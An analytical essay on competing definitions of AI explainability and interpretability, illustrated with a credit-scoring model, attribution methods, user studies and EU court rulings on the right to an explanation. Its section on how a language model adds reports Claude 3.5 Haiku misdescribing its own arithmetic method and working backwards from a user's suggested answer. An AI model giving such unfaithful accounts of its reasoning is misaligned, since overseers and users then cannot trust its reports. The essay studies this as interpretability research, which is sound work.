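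Seven of the 15 also said that people can use the two words interchangeably. At least two of those seven must have been among the ten who tied explainability to outputs, so some experts apparently treat the words as synonyms but define them differently when asked.

The sample of 15 is small. Dhaini and colleagues approached 94 experts, and those who agreed to talk may care more about terminology than the rest. Only three worked in the United States, where NIST has most influence, and the researchers warn against generalising from their percentages. Still, the interviews ran from December 2023 to September 2024, starting at least ten months after NIST released its framework, and the framework's vocabulary had not caught on in this group.

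The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Broniatowski quotes, defines interpretable and explainable models differently. For Rudin, developers make a model interpretable by restricting its form so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject. For instance, a lender might require that an extra missed payment never raises a score. An explainable model is a black box with a second model built afterwards to explain it. Rudin would therefore call the loan formula interpretable, while NIST would say that printing the formula provides explainability.

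| Who | Word for understanding a result | Word for understanding the workings |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Explainability | Explainability |
| OECD | Explainability | No separate word; an account of the algorithm is optional |
| NIST | Interpretability for "why", explainability for "how" | Explainability |
| Rudin | Explainability, by means of a second model | Interpretability, by means of a model that people can follow |
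| Lipton | Post-hoc explanation | Transparency |
| Most of the experts interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues | Explainability | Interpretability |

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean understanding how a model works, while NIST uses it to mean access to information, whether or not a person understands it.

This confusion could cost the bank money if its contract with the software firm calls for an "explainable" model. A firm that follows NIST would deliver an account of the model's mechanism. One that follows most of the interviewed experts would deliver reasons for individual results, and one that follows Rudin could deliver a black box with a separate program to explain it. All three would have met the contract. The bank would do better to replace the word with a list of questions it needs to be able to answer, such as which changes would have reversed a refusal.

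Reviews of the literature have found similar inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues searched eight databases, most recently in January 2024, and counted the words in the definitions they found. In definitions of explainability, "human" occurs nine times and "user" eight times, but "internal" only twice. This points towards the OECD's meaning, although the review included only studies with real users, whose definitions were likely to mention users anyway. "Interpretable" occurs three times, so some researchers were defining one disputed word with another.

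*In Terms of Explainability* finds that no universally applicable definition exists. It sets out four earlier definitions of an explanation, which disagree about how much an explanation has to achieve, a more basic question than mechanism versus meaning. Three require an explanation to make its subject understandable or interpretable to its audience. The fourth, whose wording the paper adopts, requires only that it contribute to someone's understanding. A bank could meet this weaker standard with a letter that helped the applicant a little but left them mostly confused.

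### Who needs the mechanism, and who has to supply it

According to NIST, explainability makes a system easier to debug and monitor, and allows more thorough documentation, audit and governance. In the loan example, this helps the software firm's engineers and the bank's auditors. Interpretability mainly helps whoever has to use the result. But NIST also says that descriptions of how a system functions should suit the user's role, knowledge and skill, so users should still get some account of the mechanism.

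NIST says much less about who has to provide an explanation than about who needs one. The agency's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the framework as voluntary and covering the design, development, use and evaluation of AI, so it is meant for both the software firm and the bank. NIST observes that a developer may see a characteristic such as explainability differently from a deployer. It says that deciding whether AI is the right tool for a purpose, and how to use it responsibly, is "the joint responsibility of all AI actors". It encourages developers to test transparency tools in cooperation with deployers, and suggests that both consider adjusting their transparency practices when the consequences are severe.

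This is reasonable advice for two companies that get on well but, like UNESCO's Recommendation, it doesn't settle what the firm must tell the bank before the bank can write to the applicant. A third company may also be involved. *In Terms of Explainability* points out that one system can explain another, as when a phone app explains the behaviour of a coffee machine. A bank could likewise buy its credit model from one firm and its explanation software from another, and if the explanations were wrong, each of the three companies could blame the other two.

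NIST is rewriting the framework, so it now has a chance to be more specific. The first instructions were unrelated to explainability. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the annotated online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a companion document on critical infrastructure. On 9 December it released a draft of the full successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's current name for AI in general. The 2023 definitions stand until NIST adopts a final version.

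## Whether one kind of understanding gives the other

A bank could accept the wrong kind of explanation if it could derive the right kind from it. Its staff might work out the reasons for any refusal from a full account of the parts, or an auditor might work out the parts from enough good reasons for individual refusals. Both are possible with the loan formula. An auditor can use it to write the applicant's letter, and anyone who knows the form of the equation can recover its four numbers from the exact probabilities for four well-chosen applications. But the loan formula is about as simple as models get, and both inferences become difficult in models only slightly more complex.

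### A rule with two flags

Suppose the bank adds a small check with two flags before the loan formula. One flag is on if the application form mentions an existing loan, and the other is on if the credit file shows one. If exactly one flag is on, the two records disagree, and the check sends the application to a loan officer. This applicant's form mentions a loan and her file does not, so her application goes to a loan officer.

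Few parts are easier to understand. Anyone can say what the two inputs stand for and work out the result in all four cases. But UNESCO also asks for each building block's contribution to the outcome. If the flags are the blocks, an explanation must also say how much each one contributed.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a common way to answer is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and is the basis of SHAP. An analyst starts from a comparison case, switches the inputs to the applicant's own values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the result, which is 1 if the check fires and 0 if it doesn't. Since the order can matter, the analyst averages each input's changes over all possible orders.

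In the average case, assuming all four combinations of flags are equally common, the check fires half the time, so the starting point is 0.5. Setting the form flag to "on" leaves the average at 0.5, because the file flag is still off in only half the cases. Setting the file flag to "off" next raises the result to 1. In this order, the form flag gets 0 and the file flag gets 0.5. In the other order the values swap, so each flag gets 0.25 on average.

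The applicant can also be compared with someone who has both flags off, for whom the check does not fire. Turning on the form flag raises the result from 0 to 1. The file flag is off for both people, so it changes nothing, whichever flag is considered first. The form flag's share is therefore 1 and the file flag's is 0.

| Comparison | Result there | Form flag's share | File flag's share |
|---|---|---|---|
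| Both flags off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both flags on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the file flag on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the form flag on, like the applicant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all four | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The general formula, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) sets out in a survey of such methods, covers any number of inputs, n:

share of input i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

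The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i. The last bracket is the change that input i makes at that point. Here v(S) is the expected result when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the comparison. The comparison enters through v, and the formula does not determine which comparison to use. Even "the average case" depends on which applications are averaged. If the two flags agreed in 90 per cent of applications, with the rest split evenly between the two kinds of mismatch, each flag would get 0.45 instead of 0.25.

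The choice of comparison could also change the main reason for the refusal in the loan formula, but each input there had a fixed weight. A missed payment, for example, always subtracts 0.8. The form flag has no such fixed effect. Turning it on makes the check fire if the file flag is off and stops it from firing if the file flag is on. The 1 and the 0 correctly explain why the check fired for her and not for someone with no loan on either record, but they have to be swapped if the comparison is with someone who has a loan on both.

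The explanation "your form and your file disagree" still makes the outcome clear. The example shows only that understanding every part need not yield a single figure for what each part contributed. An explanation that treats the two flags as a pair avoids this problem.

### Simple parts that are hard to combine

Two flags have only four combinations, but sixty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion billion, too many for anyone to find the reasons for a result by trying them all. An analyst needs a faster method, and for some models made of simple parts there probably isn't one that always works.

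Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied ensembles, in which several models vote on each case. They call a type of model interpretable, for a given question, if a computer can always answer that question efficiently. This is a claim about computing time, and they distinguish it from how well people understand a model. They proved results for five questions:

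| Question about one result | One decision tree | A fixed number of trees | Linear models enough to make it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts guarantee the result, whatever the others are? | Efficient | Efficient | 2 |
| What is the smallest number of facts whose change could reverse it? | Efficient | Efficient | 2 |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Hard | 5 |
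| In what share of cases with these facts is the result the same? | Efficient | Efficient | 1 |
| What is each input's Shapley share? | Efficient | Efficient | 1 |

The second question is the one a refused applicant would ask. With one formula and yes-or-no inputs, it is easy to find the fewest changes that would get the loan approved. The applicant can rank the possible changes by how much each would raise the score, then work down the list until the score is high enough. Now suppose the bank adds a second formula, as readable as the first, and approves a loan only if both formulas do. A change that raises one score may lower the other, so this method no longer works.

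The proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly a given target. Two linear formulas can express it. One gives a yes if the chosen numbers add up to at least the target, and the other if they add up to at most the target, so both give a yes only when the total equals the target. A quick method for explaining every such pair of formulas would therefore also solve subset sum quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The difficulty arises because each formula's score is turned into a yes or no before the two are combined. It would disappear if the bank added the two scores instead, because the sum of two linear scores is another linear score.

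Trees do better, but explaining even a fixed number of them can take a very long time. The running time of the methods that Bassan and colleagues describe can grow like m^k, where k is the number of trees and m is the number of possible results in each. For three trees with 16 results each, m^k is 4,096. For the ensemble of 500 such trees described earlier, it has more than 600 digits. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise developers who care about explanations to use fewer, deeper trees. Ensembles can stay hard to explain even when every model in them is tiny.

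In these results, "hard" means that no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP or a similar conjecture that most experts reject is true. The Shapley results also assume that the inputs are statistically independent, which income and length of credit history are not. The results describe the worst case as the number of inputs grows, so a bank with three inputs can ignore them, and a bank with sixty may be able to use ordinary solving software on its particular model. The survey of combinatorial methods also describes TreeSHAP, a program that calculates Shapley shares for tree ensembles efficiently. This is compatible with the hardness result if the ensemble adds up its trees' numbers, because the shares can then be added up tree by tree, which is not possible when the trees vote.

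The theorems refute the general claim that reasons for a result are easy to find whenever every part of a model is simple, but they don't prove that any particular credit model is impossible to explain.

### Knowing the rules but not the case

Someone can also know all the rules and still lack a fact. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) describes two versions of a toy hiring system. In each round, a recruiter chooses a job (accounting, sales or IT) and a gender, and an applicant applies with a job and a gender. The applicant gets an offer if both match. The two choose at the same time, so the applicant can't adapt to the recruiter. The versions differ only in whether the applicant sees the recruiter's preference afterwards.

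Suppose a woman applies for IT when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. In the open version, she learns that she would have got the offer if she had applied for sales. In the closed version, she knows only that the recruiter wanted one of the other five combinations, so she can't name any change that would certainly have worked.

In Finkbeiner and Siber's logic, the applicant counts as knowing every way the system can behave. She understands the mechanism perfectly in both versions, but only one is explainable to her. A borrower who has the loan formula but not the bank's file on her is in much the same position. This is a good argument for including the person's own data in any definition of explainability, and it helps explain why two identical systems might deserve different verdicts.

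### What people do with a model they can see

The arguments so far depend on the reader having unlimited patience. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on 3,800 ordinary people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw a black box. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so differences in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

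In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-input model's weights guessed its predictions best. People who could see all eight weights of the larger model guessed worst, worse even than people shown a black-box model. The two-input result gives modest support to the idea that understanding a model's parts helps people anticipate its outcomes.

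It didn't make them use the model better. They reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the eight-input black box did, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it any more closely. On ordinary apartments they should have, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the model's weights corrected the price less than people who didn't, even though seeing the bathroom weight should have helped them spot the problem.

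| Experiment | People | What was different | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the unusual mix of rooms | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

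Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that people who are busy with the weights don't look properly at the apartment. The third experiment fits this explanation, because everyone in it had already looked at each apartment. Another possibility was that people who had just guessed the model's high prediction stayed close to their own guess. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing and the effect came back, so guessing can't fully explain the effect.

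The participants were members of the public doing a short task for a few dollars, with one model of one housing market. A professional auditor with a month to study the model and a reputation at stake may do much better. Participants who used the two-input model could also see six facts that it ignored, so some may have thought it crude. Still, the results are strong enough to rule out the assumption that showing people a model's parts will help them catch its errors.

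Later studies mostly find small effects. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals and showed about half of them curves of exactly how the model used each input. Among those who had to decide whether to rely on the model, 63.9% did so with the curves and 60.2% without. The average error across the whole study was 109 bikes with the curves and 116 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second weakly favoured transparency. The researchers calculate that they would have needed about 1,289 people to detect an effect that small reliably. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share who relied on the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. Participants saw the curves only once, before they started, which may have been too early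 to be useful.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) is more encouraging. Its 42 participants received information about a model with known weak spots, and their predictions had an average error of 99, compared with 121 for the model. But every participant got some help, so we can't tell from these preliminary results how much was due to the explanations and how much to common sense. Participants also answered only about half of the questions about the model correctly, compared with the fifth expected from guessing.

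How much an explanation helps may also depend on how people reason with it. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tested how well people could predict an AI's classification of mushrooms. Checking attributes one after another against thresholds gave 74.6% accuracy with an explanation and 63.2% without, while rough mental arithmetic gave 64.6% with and 60.9% without. This difference may be another reason to expect mixed results from studies that simply show everyone the weights.

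### How a language model adds

The opposite inference starts with an account that a person can follow and concludes that the parts worked that way. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes a counterexample. It traces the circuits, or groups of connected features, that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One path estimated that the answer was near 92. Another worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15, and the two paths together gave 95.

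When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This is probably because it learned to describe arithmetic from text that people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without anyone giving it a method. A reader who took the description literally would expect a step inside the model that carries the 1, but the circuits the researchers found had no such step.

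Research on other models also suggests that language models don't add as people do on paper. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three medium-sized models that represent numbers as points along a spiral. They propose that the models add by a kind of rotation, like adding hours on a clock face. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tested four models that write an answer from left to right and seem to look only one digit ahead for a carry. To add 147 and 255, such a model would add the middle digits, 4 and 5, get 9, and carry nothing into the hundreds. It would begin its answer with 3, but the correct sum is 402, because the carry from the last digits turns the 9 into a 10.

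The false description matters because of errors like this. The school method, done properly, gets that sum right, so someone who believed that one of these four models used it would have no reason to test numbers with several carries in a row, which is where the models failed.

Models sometimes describe their work accurately. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its circuits, which did compute the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number and the user suggested an answer, it worked backwards from the suggestion to find steps that would lead there. The two explanations looked equally reasonable. Circuit tracing is incomplete, so the researchers' account may also miss part of the real calculation, but there is good evidence against Claude's claim that it adds by carrying.

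The problem arises for the assistant that writes recommendations for the loan officers, but not for the bank's letter, because software calculates the letter's reasons from the loan formula.

People can make a similar mistake. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wiggly lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a coloured overlay marked that stretch. The participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

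Of the 51 people whose overlay was fully correct, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. Only 12 of those 23 could name the peaks and valleys afterwards. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues point out that some may have known the rule without finding the words for it. But it is possible to predict a system well with the wrong idea of how it works, so a bank's ability to anticipate its model's decisions is poor evidence that its staff understand the model.

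The participants' own sense of understanding was no better a guide. When the researchers shifted the overlay to cover only 55% of the right stretch, average accuracy fell from 69% to 52.5%, close to guessing. Yet 37% of the participants who saw the shifted overlay agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw the correct one.

### Explanations that disagree

An auditor might try to avoid such mistakes by using a standard attribution method instead of asking the model. But there are several such methods, and they can give different results for the same prediction.

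The two-flag check shows this. In LIME, a popular alternative to SHAP, an analyst samples cases near the applicant's, records the model's results, and fits a straight-line formula to them. The formula's weights are the explanation. If the sample contains all four combinations of flags equally often, the best straight-line formula predicts 0.5 for everyone and gives both flags a weight of zero. The Shapley method, with the same four combinations as its average case, gave each flag 0.25. If the analyst keeps the sample closer to the applicant, so that each flag has her value three times out of four, LIME gives the form flag a weight of +0.5 and the file flag −0.5, even though the rule and the applicant are the same in all three calculations.

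All of these numbers are calculated correctly. LIME's zeros correctly describe the best straight line, but that line is useless for this rule. An analyst who checked how well the line fitted would notice this, but a customer who received only the two zeros would conclude that neither record mattered.

Disagreement like this also occurs with real models. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), researchers had already studied it by 2022 for different methods applied to one fixed model. The paper studies one method applied to different models. It finds that tree-based and linear models can make identical predictions and still receive systematically different attributions, whether the analyst uses SHAP or LIME. An attribution is supposed to describe the model, so one would hope for different attributions if the models really work differently. But this means that if a bank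 replaced its model with another that makes the same decisions, its letters could contain different reasons.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* reviews known flaws in SHAP and proposes corrected scores, which keep the Shapley averaging but replace v with a function based on which sets of facts logically guarantee the result. The new scores are more rigorous for explaining what guarantees a result, but they add another method that can disagree with the others.

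*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk models, sensibly advises treating an attribution as evidence about a model, "not a transcript of it". People can also manipulate explanations to hide what a model does.

### What an explanation shows about a mistake

Even if the methods agreed and were accurate, an applicant might still want to know whether the bank got her case wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats the ability to contest decisions as central to people's agency and examines how far counterfactual explanations support it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show that standard explanations can reveal an error somewhere near the applicant's case but not that the decision about her was wrong.

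They judge a decision by the bank's own standards. It is correct if the bank would have reached it with accurate data and the true probability that people with her details repay. They then consider what happens when an explanation clashes with common sense, and assume for the sake of argument that common sense is right:

- **Counterfactuals.** The bank refused one applicant on 33,000 and would have approved her on 34,000. If people that similar should get the same answer, one of the two decisions is wrong. But it could be the approval.
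- **LIME.** The explanation implies that asking for a bigger loan would improve her chances, which seems absurd. If LIME's line fits well enough, the model's probabilities are off somewhere nearby. They may be right for her, or wrong by too little to matter.
- **Anchors.** This method finds a few facts that almost guarantee the result, such as a short credit history that leads to refusal whatever else is true. If she believes that a steady job should be enough for approval, and enough of the nearby cases have both a steady job and a short history, the bank has decided at least one of them wrongly. It needn't be hers.

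Nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, so none of this gives the bank a reason to change her result, though it could justify a closer look.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would do more. The simplest is an error in her data that, once corrected, reverses the result. Another is a relevant fact missing from the model's inputs, such as a signed contract for a better job. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the software firm retrains a complicated model 100 times, varying only choices it had no strong reason to make one way or the other, and 30 versions approve her. Either those 30 or the other 70 are wrong, so a version picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her, assuming her data are accurate.

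The proofs cover only these three explanation methods. The researchers expect that other methods, including circuit analysis, also wouldn't be enough on their own, but they haven't proved it. The result is also narrower than the title suggests, because a good letter usually contains more than a counterfactual. If the letter mentions the two missed payments, for instance, the applicant can look for the first kind of evidence.

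A full account of the parts would not settle the matter either. Only the software firm, or someone with its data, can check the 0.8 against past loans or retrain the model 100 times.

### Simple models and honest simplifications

Supporters of simple models can reply that most of these problems are avoidable. If a developer uses one short scorecard, or a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, the same few numbers describe the model's parts and explain its outcome. No flags interact, nobody has to solve a subset-sum problem to write a letter, and reasons read directly from the card can't misdescribe the calculation.

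The apartment experiments support this more than their headline result suggests. The researchers invented the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see the $350,000 weight and knew it would make the model's prediction wrong. They note that such a case would have been much harder to find with a black box. So seeing the parts helped the experts who designed the test find an error, but not the members of the public who took it.

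A simple model loses some accuracy, though often not much. In credit scoring, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes the advantage of tree ensembles over logistic regression as material but not overwhelming. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The black box scored 0.917 and an additive model of separate curves scored 0.900. Whether that gap matters depends on the use. The more accurate model could be worth a lot of money to a lender with a million applicants, and it could get some borrowers a loan they would otherwise be refused.

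The same comparison also supports the other side. A predictor built entirely from the black box's SHAP explanations scored 0.895, almost as high as the additive model, so the explanations had kept most of the information useful for the task. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations can be a good combination. That is fair for prediction, but an applicant gets only one explanation and can't average out its faults across the whole collection.

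Defenders of explanations can also say that an explanation can leave things out and still be true. "Your form and your file disagree" omits every Shapley value and is a better explanation than any of them. "The model estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately" omits nearly everything that happened inside Claude, but as far as anyone knows it is true. The story about carrying the 1 is no shorter or easier to follow, and it is false. A reader could add detail to the first two explanations without retracting anything, but detail about the circuits contradicts the third.

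This seems the right test for a simplification, and it answers much of the worry about process-level intelligibility, since an applicant can receive a true account without understanding the parts. But someone needs a way to check that account. The bank can check an account of the loan formula by rerunning the application with one fact changed. Reruns can also expose some false accounts that a language model gives of its own reasoning. But both accounts of the addition lead to 95, and the researchers could tell them apart only because they had access to the inside of the model, which a bank that rents the model doesn't have.

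## What European courts say a refused customer must be told

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them (Article 15(1)(h)). Like most definitions of explainability, this phrase is ambiguous. The logic involved in refusing a loan could be the formula or the reasons in the bank's letter. In the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that the customer is entitled to something close to the reasons in the letter, and gave judges and regulators a way to see the rest.

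### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract at 10 euros a month to a customer whom the judges call CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

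The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good. Yet the profiling behind the refusal had apparently marked her as unable to afford even 10 euros a month. The explanation she received was easy to follow, but it seems to have been for a different result.

A federal court found against D&B in October 2019. D&B sent CK nothing further, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that D&B had already done enough. CK took the matter to Vienna's administrative court. That court had to work out exactly what D&B should hand over, so it appointed an expert and, in February 2022, referred questions to the CJEU. The CJEU answered more than five years after CK had won.

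### What the expert asked for

The expert named four things that D&B had to give CK at a minimum, and a fifth that would let her check the other four. The loan example has an equivalent for each.

| What the expert wanted | What it would be for the loan |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor | Income of 30, two missed payments, one year of history |
| The mathematical formula | −2 + 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.3 × years |
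| The value she got for each factor | +1.5, −1.6 and +0.3 |
| The intervals within which different data get the same value | In the scorecard version, the band of incomes that earns 15 points |
| Scores from the same rule for six months before and after hers | A year of the bank's other scores |

This is a component account. With it, CK could have redone the whole calculation or paid someone to do it. The list doesn't explain why one factor counts more than another, although the Vienna judges asked separately where the parameters came from.

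The CJEU held that the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data, must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using that person's data to reach a particular result. The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Sending only a complex formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The controller must still provide an explanation when the system is complex.

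Because of the word "merely", a company still complies if it sends the formula along with a clear explanation, but the customer can't count on receiving the formula.

### Wording, context and purpose

EU legislation is equally valid in every official language, so the judges began by comparing translations. The information must be useful in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, relevant in the Romanian, and important in the Spanish and Polish. The English "meaningful" and the German *aussagekräftig* can mean either easy to understand or valuable. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another. They treated "logic" in the same way. The Czech version uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish a word for "principles", which is why the Court refers to the procedure and principles. So far the right is broad, since it covers "all relevant information" about them, which could easily include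 a formula.

The context narrows what Article 15 can mean. Article 12 requires controllers to write in plain language and to make everything people receive under Article 15 concise and intelligible. The judges also noted that Article 15 covers the significance and likely consequences of the processing, which regulators' guidelines say a company should illustrate with "real, tangible examples". A formula alone does not explain the processing in plain language or illustrate its consequences.

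The Court also considered the purpose of an explanation. Article 22 lets people express their view of certain automated decisions and contest them, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons. The judges also relied on recital 71, a passage in the GDPR's preamble that mentions a right to an explanation. Article 22 repeats the recital's other safeguards, such as human intervention, but omits the explanation. The Court found that right in Article 15 instead, which made it part of the binding text.

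The judges describe this as a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism" and of the result, which seems to match both halves of UNESCO's definition. Two paragraphs later they reject the formula and the full list of steps as explanations, so an outline of the mechanism must be enough.

I would expect a critic to object to the step from form to content.

The duty to write clearly concerns how a company presents information, but the Court also uses it to decide what the company can leave out. D&B could have put a plain summary first and the formula after it. Under the heading "No Market for Domain Experts", NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* questions whether the Court helped consumers by treating the formula as too complicated for them. It adds that the guidelines the judges cite on clarity sound as if they were meant to protect trade secrets. A consumer group could have read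 the formula on behalf of CK and thousands of other people.

In the Court's defence, most refused customers will never consult an expert, so most would be better off with the letter than the formula if they could have only one.

### Saying what would have changed the result

The judges suggested that the Vienna court might find it enough for D&B to tell CK to what extent a change in CK's personal data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues had recommended this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, eight years earlier.

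This works less well when the company that calculates the score doesn't make the final decision. Unless D&B knew the phone operator's threshold, it could tell CK how her score would have changed, but not whether the change would have been enough for the operator to accept her. The result D&B has to explain is her credit profile, so it may be able to comply without mentioning the operator's threshold.

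The Court deals separately with errors in the data, which a counterfactual can hide. Under the opening sentence of Article 15(1), people can already see the personal data a company holds on them. A customer may well need both the data and the explanation, because she can find an error in the data and the explanation helps her see whether it affected the decision.

According to the English text of the judgment, the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release from the same day, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but its wording fits better with a duty to explain a procedure.

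### Checking that the explanation is true

The Court's phrase "actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, a requirement the OECD only implies. A customer may not be able to tell whether the explanation she receives is faithful, so the Vienna judges asked whether the information had to be full enough for CK to verify it. They reasoned that otherwise any controller could send false information and the right would be worthless.

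The CJEU never answered this directly and instead dealt with the contradiction in CK's case. If D&B did not send her the profile it made for the operator, she can demand it, because it is her personal data. D&B must also explain any difference between the result it sent her and the actual profiling result.

That helps CK, who could see that something was wrong because D&B had rated her highly, yet she was refused a phone contract on the basis of its assessment. If D&B had sent her a poor score with the same remark about equal weighting, she would have had no contradiction to point to.

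Even a formula wouldn't settle the matter by itself. Suppose the software firm in the loan case wants to hide the penalty for missed payments, and produces this formula instead of the real one:

s = −3.3 + 0.04 × income + 0.3 × years of history

For an income of 30 and one year of history, the false formula gives −1.8, the applicant's real score, so she could check the arithmetic and find nothing wrong. The difference appears only when someone tries another case. For a person with the same income and history but no missed payments, the real formula gives −0.2 and the false one still gives −1.8. The expert's fifth item, a year of other people's scores with the data behind them, was so useful because it would leave a company very little room to invent a formula.

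### What the judge can see

Other people's scores are personal data too, and D&B regarded its method as a trade secret. Austrian law, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion, and according to heise online's *ECJ*, Austria will have to repeal or amend it.

If a controller thinks the information would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the Court instead requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides whether the customer gets all or part of the information. The customer should not end up with nothing.

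This can give the reviewer the component account and the customer the process account. It is also the best way so far to check the company's explanation, because a judge with the formula and a sample of scores can compare them with what the company told the customer. The company risks fairly little, since the GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy.

This arrangement has a weakness, because the protected information the controller must hand over is information it would otherwise have to give the customer. If she is entitled only to an outline, a company could argue that the formula falls outside that duty and the judge has no reason to see it. The Vienna judges had asked whether a court could use the secret material to check the explanation's accuracy, but the CJEU's answer covers only the weighing of interests. A national court could reasonably reply to the company that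 it can't tell whether an explanation describes the procedure "actually applied" without seeing the procedure. Data protection authorities can also demand all the information they need for their work.

Someone still has to understand the material. In the Vienna case, the company described its method as equal weighting, but the court needed an expert to tell it what to ask for.

### Why the scoring company had to explain

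The phone operator refused CK as a customer, but D&B had the duty to explain. This follows from the CJEU's judgment of 7 December 2023 in C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, cites SCHUFA's own figure of about 68 million people on file, nearly the whole adult population.

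Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how banks used to refer refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and the bank made the decision. The CJEU ended this by holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision, if the score plays a decisive part in a third party's action and that action significantly affects the person.

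Without this rule, the right to an explanation could easily have gone unmet. The scoring company, which knows the logic, could deny having made a decision, and the company that made the decision may know nothing about the logic.

Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Bloomberg Law's *EU Court Delivers Blow to Consumer Credit Rating Firm Schufa* (2023) therefore goes a little too far in describing the judgment as a ban on giving SCHUFA's scores "a determining role" in credit decisions.

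D&B owed CK an explanation because it processed her data to produce a score. A developer that only writes the formula does not process her data, so it does not necessarily have to explain.

| Arrangement | Who calculates the score | Who probably owes the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A credit bureau scores people and sells the scores | The bureau | The bureau, if the buyer relies heavily on the score |
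| A bank buys a model and runs it itself | The bank | The bank |
| A software firm runs the model on the bank's instructions | The firm | The bank, which decides why and how to use the data |

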